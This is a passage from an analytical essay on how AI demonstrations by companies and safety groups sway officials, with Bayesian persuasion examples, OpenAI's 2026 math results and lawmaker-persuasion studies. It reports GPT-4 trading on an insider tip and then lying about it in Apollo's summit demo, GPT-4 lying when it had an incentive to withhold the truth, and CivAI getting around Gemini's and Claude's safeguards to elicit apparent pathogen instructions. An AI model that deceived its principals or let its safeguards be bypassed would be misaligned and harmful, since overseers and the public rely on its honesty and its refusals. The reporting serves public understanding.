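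The company now picks a test that a transformative system always passes and an ordinary one passes 3 times in 7. It tells the official exactly how the test works and promises to report the result either way. Out of 100 such systems, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 transformative systems | 30 | 0 |
| 70 ordinary systems | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Of the 60 systems that pass, 30 are transformative. A pass therefore raises the official's belief that the system is transformative to 0.5, which is just enough to justify acting, and the official acts 60% of the time. The official reasons correctly and knows everything the company knows. Yet a test that only transformative systems pass would lead the official to act 30% of the time, so the company has doubled its success rate.

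The company can get the official to act at most 60% of the time. A rational person's belief after a test, averaged over all possible results, must equal their belief before it, which here is 0.3. Since the official needs a belief of at least 0.5 to act, the chance of acting can be at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. An easier test would produce more passes, but each pass would then leave the official's belief below 0.5, so the official would not act.

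The official gets no benefit from this demonstration. Suppose that acting on a transformative system is worth +1, acting on an ordinary one is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0, which is why the threshold is 0.5. Over 100 systems, the company's test leads to 30 good decisions and 30 bad ones, for a total of zero, the same as if the official had never acted.

If the official picks the test, a perfect one would lead to 30 decisions to act, all correct, for a total of +30. An imperfect test is still much better than the company's. If 90% of transformative systems and 10% of ordinary ones pass, the official acts 34 times and is right 27 times, for a total of +20.

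The official can also gain by being harder to convince. If the official would act only at a belief of 0.75 or more, the company would have to choose a stricter test, one that an ordinary system passes only 1 time in 7. The official would then act 40 times and be right 30 of them, again for a total of +20. This works only if the company believes the official will hold to that standard. The company might reasonably suspect a bluff, because an official whose belief had reached 0.6 would expect to gain by acting.

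The model assumes that presenters report every result and that the official knows how often an ordinary system would pass. Both assumptions favor presenters. An official who thinks an ordinary system would pass 1 time in 7, when the true figure is 3 in 7, will end up with a belief of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The Einstein briefing that Weil staged for members of Congress probably misled some of them in this way, because a much weaker tool could have written a decent profile of Einstein.

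A company can make a strict test lenient by retrying it in private. Suppose an ordinary system passes a test only 5% of the time. If the company runs the test 11 times and reports only the best attempt, it has a 43% chance of reporting a pass, almost exactly the 3 in 7 that suits the company best.

### When outsiders choose the problems

Mathematicians have run something close to a test that the audience picks. In a project called First Proof, leading researchers set ten problems from their own fields. They had already solved the problems, so they could tell a correct answer from one that was merely plausible. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten in February and published its attempts. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model in a second round in June got six or seven of ten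 right.

The model's six correct proofs were a triumph, given that the problems were research-level, though a headline about a C– makes the result sound like a failure. A company that chose its own examples could have presented only those proofs. The outsiders also made the three or four failures public.

Epoch AI has tried to make this permanent with a collection of unsolved problems. *About FrontierMath* says that the set can provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics, because the problems stay the same as models change. The difficulty of the problems matters as much as the number. When Bloom helped Epoch AI pick 68 important Erdős problems, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of that calibre by August 2026. His estimate is subjective, and others would draw up a different list, but it is still more informative than a count that treats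 a famous conjecture and a forgotten exercise equally.

### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company published 722 papers in 372 groups. About 9.3% of the problems therefore led to a published group of results.

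Some of the groups contain only partial progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share that OpenAI described as fully solved at 63%, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those the model attempted. A mathematician who gave the model a problem from the same set should have expected it to fail about nine times out of ten. Nobody could have learned this from the ten showpieces in August.

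The successes included a first-rate paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. The model proved that none have a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The Straits Times put his remark at the top of its story, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

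OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, for 300 of its top results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) compares this with a total of 719 manuscripts, which gives about 42%. The total excludes three papers that OpenAI had removed over a sign error. OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen others within two days. Corrections are normal in research mathematics, but the other 58% of the papers depended on human readers to find any mistakes. Some papers also rely on others in the release. The one on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two, so an error in either would undermine it.

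### What a checked proof settles

A computer-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, regardless of who found it, what they hoped to gain, how many other attempts failed or how the result was staged. A person still has to confirm that the code states the famous problem and not an easier, related one. For the zeta result, that takes a few minutes because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition. None of the demonstrations by Dostert, Tesla or Google gave their audiences evidence this strong.

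A demonstration does not show how much the result cost. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), which quotes Scientific American. The Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier had needed about 10,000 agents. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated that each result cost $100 to $1,000, based on OpenAI's statement that an average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each group of results cost about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still low compared with a mathematician's salary. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more.

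OpenAI left some of the work of explaining and checking its results to other people. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's papers as hard to understand in places and incomplete in their citations, and invites students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. OpenAI pledged $5 million to support mathematicians who review AI-generated work. People had also helped prepare the manuscripts for the August results with the model, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The help came after the model had found the arguments, so it doesn't weaken the claim of discovery, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much labour such a system would save.

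The method is also largely unknown. OpenAI published prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) that OpenAI had not explained its procedure, the model's design or how it had trained the model. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He thought outsiders could tell almost nothing from the initial report.

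Marcus wrote in a hurry before a flight the day after the release, and he overstated his case when he said that nobody knew anything about the failure rate. OpenAI had given the figure of 4,000 problems. His other objections hold up. A proof is equally valid whether it comes from a general reasoner or a system that can only do mathematics, so an official cannot tell from the proofs alone which of the two OpenAI has built, and would need to know before deciding whether to rely on the model for anything besides mathematics.

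Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had read about ten of the papers when he gave an interview published on 15 October. He found a few of the ideas inventive and much of the rest hard to understand, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026). He called the zeta result the biggest advance on the Riemann hypothesis in five decades. He also said that the release had disrupted junior researchers' projects without warning, and that the companies' competition to release more capable systems was harming human understanding and safety.

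Tao's concern was different from Marcus's. He accepted that the model had done important mathematics and asked how it was affecting mathematicians. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, had already made a related argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He holds that mathematics exists to produce understanding, and that answers without it are worth less than outsiders suppose, because people who lack that understanding can't work out what to ask next. An advisory group of leading mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped to set up, asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers cannot use. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but refused to stop the tests, saying it needed them to develop better tools for science.

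Practical value is a separate matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he says that ignoring them for this reason would misunderstand how mathematics progresses, and he expects people who absorbed the new ideas to find uses for some of them. He is probably right about the long run, but a company's investors have to decide what its shares are worth this year.

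### The opposite error

In the persuasion example, an official who ignores all demonstrations because of edited videos and missing denominators does exactly as well as one who follows the company's test. This official never acts, and so avoids all 30 bad decisions but misses all 30 good ones, for the same score of zero.

Recent history suggests that disbelief has been the more common mistake. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped* and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

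Todd included himself. He was more bullish than most and had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Critics in 2025 were right that the released version of o3 scored about 10% rather than 25%, and the difference mattered to customers. But both scores were far too low to guide a government planning two or three years ahead.

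Todd's exercise covers a period of very fast progress. A similar one for the decade after 1954 would have shown that the sceptics predicted better than the Georgetown team. The exercise also favours things that people can score, such as FrontierMath problems, which have definite answers, and revenue, which appears in accounts. AI may have done better on these than on work whose quality is hard to judge, in which case his results overstate how much forecasters underestimated AI as a whole.

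Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued along these lines in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

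Good demonstrations use tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing a proof that passes a checker or hacking into a system. This makes them unusually trustworthy evidence about the task itself, which is why some of the doubts about Mythos faded. But because AI is best at these tasks, officials and investors mostly see it at its strongest. If there is a large gap between AI's ability on these tasks and on tasks that are harder to check, the error in generalising from demonstrations will grow as they become more impressive.

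The size of the gap between what a demonstration shows and what a model can do remains uncertain, because measurements are worst for open-ended work. A model might give excellent policy advice without anyone being able to prove it. Oren Cass thought the AI-written tariff proposal he read had no grasp of politics, but he was one reader judging one proposal. Finding out whether a tariff was a good idea can take years, and by then the company will have replaced the model several times.

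## Do safety groups' demonstrations persuade lawmakers?

Nonprofit groups that worry about AI also demonstrate it to officials, but they show systems doing harm, whereas companies usually show them doing something useful. The groups expect lawmakers to take a danger more seriously after seeing it. No published experiment appears to have tested this on officials, so the evidence comes from participants' accounts and from research on related kinds of persuasion.

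### The guardrails that were supposed to work

Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded the California nonprofit CivAI after ChatGPT came out. They give free demonstrations of AI's dangers, which CivAI says are meant to produce "gut-level understanding".

By the start of 2026 they had given about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. Their app got around the safeguards of two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then gave what looked like instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Hiregowdara told TIME that senior congressional staff who worked on national security were shocked at one meeting. Two weeks earlier, he said, an AI company's lobbyists had told them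 that guardrails prevented this.

The lobbyists may have been talking about newer models, which TIME says resist such tricks better. If they meant all models, the demonstration proved them wrong. The staff could see that the safeguards had failed, but they had to trust others about the biology. TIME's reporter, who is not a biologist, couldn't tell whether the instructions would work, and most of the officials presumably couldn't either. Hiregowdara said that independent experts had found them "by and large correct". Google replied that it could not verify the research because it had been unable to review it, and Anthropic's own trials had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet below the company's threshold for danger.

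CivAI's sessions for state officials were easier to judge. In May 2025 it showed legislative staff in Sacramento fake news stories, phishing emails and a clone of the voice and image of Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic California Assembly member who had agreed to be the example. Anyone who knew Lowenthal could tell how good the clone was. He called the session "a wake-up call for policymakers", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Hansen and Hiregowdara also testified to a Texas House committee, and an Arizona security official showed their tool to election officials from all 15 counties.

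CivAI doesn't ask lawmakers for any particular policy, which makes its influence hard to trace. Half the states already had laws on election deepfakes by that month. The Sacramento event's sponsors, including Common Cause California, do campaign for legislation, so a demonstration that doesn't call for a specific policy can still help groups that do.

### An exhibition, a dishonest trader and a box of test tubes

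The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, was openly calling for a law to require national security audits of AI. On 24 February 2025 it brought research groups from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building, where congressional staff could try tools that designed viruses, faked voices and misreported where drones were. A team from MIT AI Alignment showed how a synthetic voice could phone businesses and government offices and hold a conversation. In *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), the organisers wrote that they were "confident" the event would help to motivate Congress.

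No law has been reported to result from the exhibition. The only member of Congress the organisers named as attending was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who had already chaired a House task force on AI and probably needed little persuading. People who choose to visit an exhibition on AI risk are likely to be interested in the subject already.

The audience for a demonstration at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023 included leaders from governments, civil society and AI companies. Members of a British government taskforce gave the demonstration, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, had set up GPT-4 as a trader at a struggling, imaginary investment firm. The model received a tip about a merger that it knew it should not use, traded on it, and then denied having done so.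 Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that the behaviour appeared consistently under different degrees of pressure.

Apollo made no public request with the demonstration. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that month, but the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the institute a week before the summit, so the demonstration can't have been the cause.

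In an earlier demonstration, in 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, then put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes. A colleague took them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks, according to Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. *How to solve AI biosecurity* identifies the colleague as Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector. President Biden's executive order that October included measures on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Biosecurity specialists had been asking for such screening for years, so the demonstration may have added urgency to an existing proposal.

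### Experiments on legislators

In the closest experiment on officials and AI, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with the background email.

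They treat a vivid case and a fact sheet as equally effective. They also measured only whether people clicked on links, signed up for a webinar or attended it. Someone who signs up is curious, but may not have changed their mind. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can also backfire, undermining state legislators' support for childcare policies.

Who gives the information may matter more than how vivid it is. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested face-to-face briefings about bills to help veterans on 81 members of a southern state's lower house. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some legislators, a legislative staffer gave the same information to others, and a third group heard from neither. The staffer's briefings raised the share of legislators who cosponsored a bill by about 4 percentage points, while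 the veteran's had no detectable effect. Emails and letters from professional lobbyists also had no detectable effect in three further experiments, each with about 200 legislators in a north-eastern state.

The result depends on one staffer and one campaigner, so the staffer may just have been more persuasive. If it applies to AI, advocacy groups start at a disadvantage, and officials would probably respond more to a demonstration from inside the government, such as the Homeland Security research centre's session with jailbroken models. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that, in the centre's own earlier research, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack and a model with its refusals disabled planned the same one. This comparison showed what the safeguards were preventing, which a single frightening answer would not have done.

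The setting matters too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their aides to dinner, but not by meeting the aides in the capitol. By that standard, Altman's 2023 dinner for House members was a better setting than an exhibition.

### How much do warnings move the public?

Studies of the public have measured beliefs more directly. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, spoke at Harvard. Before and after the talk, audience members estimated the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched 89 people's answers and found that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with newcomers' estimates changing the most.

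| Knew about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Most lawmakers are new to AI, so the first two rows probably better indicate how they would react. But the speaker was an author of the study, the audience had chosen to hear him, and the study had no comparison group of people who missed the talk. The event also included no demonstration, only a talk and a discussion.

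*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports a similar result from a survey of 500 people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video, and videos raised awareness more than articles did. This survey also had no comparison group, because everyone in it saw a warning. People who answer the same question twice in one sitting may also guess how the researchers hope their answer will change.

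Using AI can improve people's view of it rather than alarm them. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) found that those who tried generative AI felt at no greater personal risk from it and became more positive about it. A lawmaker who sees AI write a speech may therefore draw the opposite conclusion from one who sees it fake a colleague's voice.

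### Is it better to be vivid or personal?

Research on persuasion doesn't show that vivid examples always persuade better than statistics. In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues pooled 15 studies and found that statistics had the stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had the stronger effect on intentions. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI-generated video did not have the advantage the researchers expected over written versions of the same scenario.

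Making a risk personal looks more promising. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote with an AI system about their own lives as if a distant risk had come true. This shifted attitudes toward a policy on protecting satellites from cyberattack by 0.67 standard deviations compared with writing about something unrelated, enough to put the average participant above about 75% of the comparison group. Compared with an ordinary written scenario, the shift was 0.54 standard deviations. The effect on attitudes toward science funding was much smaller, at 0.16 compared with the written scenario, and there was no clear difference from unrelated writing.

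CivAI's practice of making a deepfake of someone in the room fits this result. Michael Moore, the Arizona official who used its tool, told Pluribus News, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." A demonstration about a pathogen or a dishonest stock trader is harder to make personal in this way.

### Half of them signed after a meeting

The best follow-up data on lawmakers comes from briefings. ControlAI, a campaign group, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. By May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 members of the UK's parliaments had signed its statement, which says superintelligent AI would compromise national security and calls for binding regulation. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that about 48.5% of those who met the group and had not already backed its campaign signed after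 the meeting.

A public signature is better evidence of a changed position than a click on a link. Parliament has also done some things that ControlAI wanted. The House of Lords held two debates, and MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. One of those MPs, Alex Sobel, later introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

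The 48.5% figure probably overstates what a briefing would do to a typical lawmaker, because a politician who agrees to discuss extinction with a stranger is probably more sympathetic than one who ignores the email. lgonza also discloses belonging to a group that works with ControlAI. Even so, ControlAI won these signatures mainly by talking to people. Nobody has compared briefings that include a demonstration with ones that don't, so how much a demonstration would add is unknown.

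### Built to misbehave

Apollo put GPT-4 in a scenario where its employer was failing, it received an illegal tip and it had a reason to lie. A critic can fairly object that this reveals little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, told the BBC that his team had to search for a while to find such a scenario, and that he found this somewhat reassuring. The audience at the summit had no way to tell how often GPT-4 would lie to a real employer.

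A constructed test can show that a failure is possible. *GPT-4 Wouldn't Lie to Me . . . Would It?* describes a test in which GPT-4 lied when it had an incentive to withhold the truth but no instruction to lie. One run was enough to refute the view that it would lie only on request. Rare failures also matter in a popular product. If people have 100 million conversations a week with a model and it deceives someone in one out of every million, it deceives people 100 times a week.

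The objection is weaker against CivAI and the Homeland Security researchers. They deliberately removed or got around the safeguards, but a terrorist would do the same. It is unclear, though, how much the AI's answers would help someone who still has to do the practical work.

### Do frightening demonstrations advertise the product?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the sales pitch. Vinsel discusses the idea in relation to AI in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

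Writers on the left and the right now make similar complaints about AI companies' own warnings. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of amplifying fear to get rules that suit it.

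The term "criti-hype" fits some safety demonstrations better than others. A tool that designs viruses makes AI look powerful, which might lead a lawmaker to decide that America needs more of it. But CivAI's app also made Google's and Anthropic's safeguards look weak, and both companies had reasons to dispute how dangerous the app was. A company gains little when congressional staff learn that its lobbyists' assurances may have been wrong.

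Some evidence goes against Lennard's claim about distraction. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that warnings about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, as Neuroscience News reported. But the study was about the public's concerns, and one AI problem could still crowd out another in Congress, which has limited time for hearings.

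### Alarm without a demonstration

Congress reacted strongly to an abstract warning in September 2026, although supporters of demonstrations argue that officials rarely act on such warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that his post had 169 million views and that some people called it a marketing ploy. Within days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat as saying that Congress should "act with urgency". Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

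Coxon had no system to show, but he had worked at both companies, which made his warning more credible than those of most campaigners. Lawmakers had also heard about the Hugging Face break-in that July, so the danger was less abstract than it would have been a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, one of the speakers Sanders invited, had investigated it.

Repeated warnings may lose their effect. According to *From catastrophic to concrete*, messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs. No study has followed the same officials through several frightening demonstrations. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, who was alarmed by the jailbroken models in April 2026, was alarmed again by Anthropic's closed-door demonstration in May.

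### What each side stands to gain

Safety groups don't sell AI models, but a successful demonstration can bring them donations, press coverage and influence, which are all easier to get if the danger looks large. Like companies, they can choose to show only their most striking result. Safety groups and AI companies also overlap, since Esvelt has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Safety groups vary in how much they disclose about their demonstrations. Apollo published a technical report that other researchers could criticise, which OpenAI did not do after showing Strawberry to security officials. MIT AI Alignment put recordings of its synthetic calls online. The Homeland Security researchers hid the names of the models they used. CivAI keeps its pathogen app private, with good reason, because publishing it could help someone make a weapon. Companies give similar reasons for keeping details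 of their cyber models secret.

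## What goes wrong when decisions follow demonstrations, and what helps?

A company that wants a contract and a charity that wants a safety law can mislead officials in the same way, by showing them something true that doesn't answer the question they have to decide. The harm depends on what happens next. A school may buy the wrong equipment, a ministry may come to rely on a company it is meant to supervise, or a competitor may cut its safety testing to catch up.

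### Scanners that missed a knife

Evolv Technologies sold schools walk-through scanners that it said used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022 a student got a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed another student. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, accused Evolv in November 2024 of making false claims about its scanners. Evolv settled without paying a fine, but had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

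Buyers who rely on short demonstrations will tend to spend money on products that look good in them. A salesperson can easily show a weapons scanner catching a gun, but a head teacher needs to know how often it will miss a knife when a thousand students arrive in a hurry, and nobody can show that in an afternoon.

Researchers also adjust their work to what they can show. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues that hype draws effort into some lines of AI research at the expense of others, and that impatient funders reward people for exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is. Its examples include the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition test in 2015 to get a better score for its marketing.

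Rules written after a demonstration can also be too narrow, covering only the danger that was shown. After Anthropic showed officials that Mythos could break into software, the executive order of June 2026 defined the models the government would review by their ability in cyber operations. That definition would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens. Officials may have covered biological risks elsewhere, and a rule about one real danger is better than none. A vivid case can also prompt a slow institution to act, and the institution can widen the rule later.

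Buyers and rule-makers can limit the damage by writing down what they need, and what failure rate they will accept, before they see a system demonstrated. The goal has to describe the need itself. DARPA named the applications for its Strategic Computing programme in advance, but contractors still had reason to work towards the next demonstration.

### When the regulator is also a customer

Officials who can't test a model have to ask the company that made it. Thais points out that when claims are exaggerated, customers, regulators and outside researchers have to check them, often without the expertise or access to do so.

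The government's handling of Mythos in spring 2026 shows how confused decisions can become after a demonstration. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, one set of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models while another was helping agencies obtain them. The NSA was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. When Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. It also worried that Anthropic would not have enough computing power to serve the government, which Anthropic denied. Officials were therefore judging whether other users could safely have access while also wanting to protect the government's own access.

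*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the companies were suggesting safety measures that would let them keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will check compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

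Most regulators depend to some extent on the companies they regulate. Drug companies, for example, run the trials of their own medicines because they know the product and can pay for the work. But the regulator decides what a trial has to measure and can demand all the results, including the bad ones. An official who attends a private preview usually has neither power. This dependence is less dangerous if the government can run its own tests, or at least set the terms of the company's tests.

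### How Washington read GPT-5

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI released increasingly capable models in stages because people and institutions need time to adjust. But officials who learn about progress from launches can draw the wrong conclusion from a bad one.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman had talked about being "scared" of what it could do, and he presented it as a "PhD-level expert" in everyone's pocket. But the software that chose which version of the model answered each question was faulty, users ran into tight usage limits, and many disliked the model's colder personality. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o for people who missed it, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

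Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on social media that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that the leading models were performing at similar levels and that companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should not happen if one model were about to improve itself far beyond the rest. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

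Sacks was more careful in the post than people often suggest when they cite it as evidence that Washington thought progress had stalled. He acknowledged "strong improvement" at the top companies and said the situation could change, though he did use the latest releases as evidence against a sudden leap to superhuman AI. The full text, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), doesn't mention GPT-5 by name.

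Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* took the launch as a sign that AGI was a very long way off. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* reported that many people now considered a slowdown inevitable, and warned that officials like Sacks could end up with "a false sense of security".

The GPT-5 launch was poor evidence of a slowdown. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model at OpenAI, as saying that the company used about 100 times more computing power in the main stage of training at each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, but did not do so for GPT-5. OpenAI used the name GPT-5 for a refinement of its existing models, although people associated that number with a huge step. If it had called o3 GPT-5 instead, the same progress might have looked much better.

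METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks the models can complete. GPT-5's result fitted the existing exponential trend. That August METR also reported a reason for caution, which was that AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed further changes before anyone could use it.

An official can work out roughly how much a disappointing launch should change their estimate of the chance that AI progress is slowing. Suppose the official put that chance at 30% before the launch, and thinks a launch this disappointing would happen 80% of the time in a slowdown and 50% of the time otherwise. The estimate should then rise to about 41%. The right adjustment was probably smaller, because much of the disappointment came from faulty software and a change in the model's personality, which could happen at any rate of progress.

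The administration's policy of removing controls on AI was already months old when GPT-5 launched, so the launch did not create it. Sacks was still warning in January 2026 that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). The launch mostly gave a convenient example to people who already believed this.

The administration's position changed with Mythos. Platformer notes that in April 2026 the administration was reportedly pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. By early May, less than nine months after Sacks's post, the White House was considering government review of new models before release, an idea its officials had ridiculed.

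Sacks was right that no company had a runaway lead, since OpenAI matched Mythos within about a month. But he was wrong to treat that as reassurance about danger in general, because a model can be good enough to break into a bank even if three competitors have models just like it.

Changing a policy when the evidence changes is reasonable, and Mythos was much stronger evidence than a badly managed launch. Policy becomes erratic when officials react to how a product was received instead of what it can do. Governments could make policy steadier by running the same tests every few months, whether or not a company has something to announce.

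### The price of disbelief

Officials who discount every demonstration avoid being fooled, but they may have to improvise when a capability turns out to be real. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim says the government had no clear rules when it had to decide who could use a dangerous model, and he blames slow legislators and dismissive officials. He describes the resulting decisions as "guided entirely by vibes". The Commerce Department's 90-minute deadline for Anthropic that June seems to have resulted from the same lack of preparation.

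An official who doubts a company's claim about a new capability can still have good reason to prepare for it. Suppose preparing costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if the capability is real. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that the capability is real exceeds 5%, so an official who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true should prepare.

This reasoning works best for cheap steps that officials can undo, such as hiring testers or agreeing on whom to call in an emergency. Banning a useful product or signing a contract worth billions needs stronger evidence. The costs of even cheap precautions add up if officials take them after every alarming demonstration. There is also a reasonable argument for having waited in 2025 to write detailed rules, because they might have suited the models of 2026 badly. That argument is less convincing as a reason not to build up the government's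 ability to test models.

### Does knowing a rival's strength make a race more dangerous?

DeepSeek's R1 led Altman to bring releases forward, and rumours about a rival's mathematics prompted OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. These cases show that news of a competitor's progress can make a company move faster, but not that the company then takes less care. Two groups of researchers have used game theory to work out when a company would take less care.

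Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
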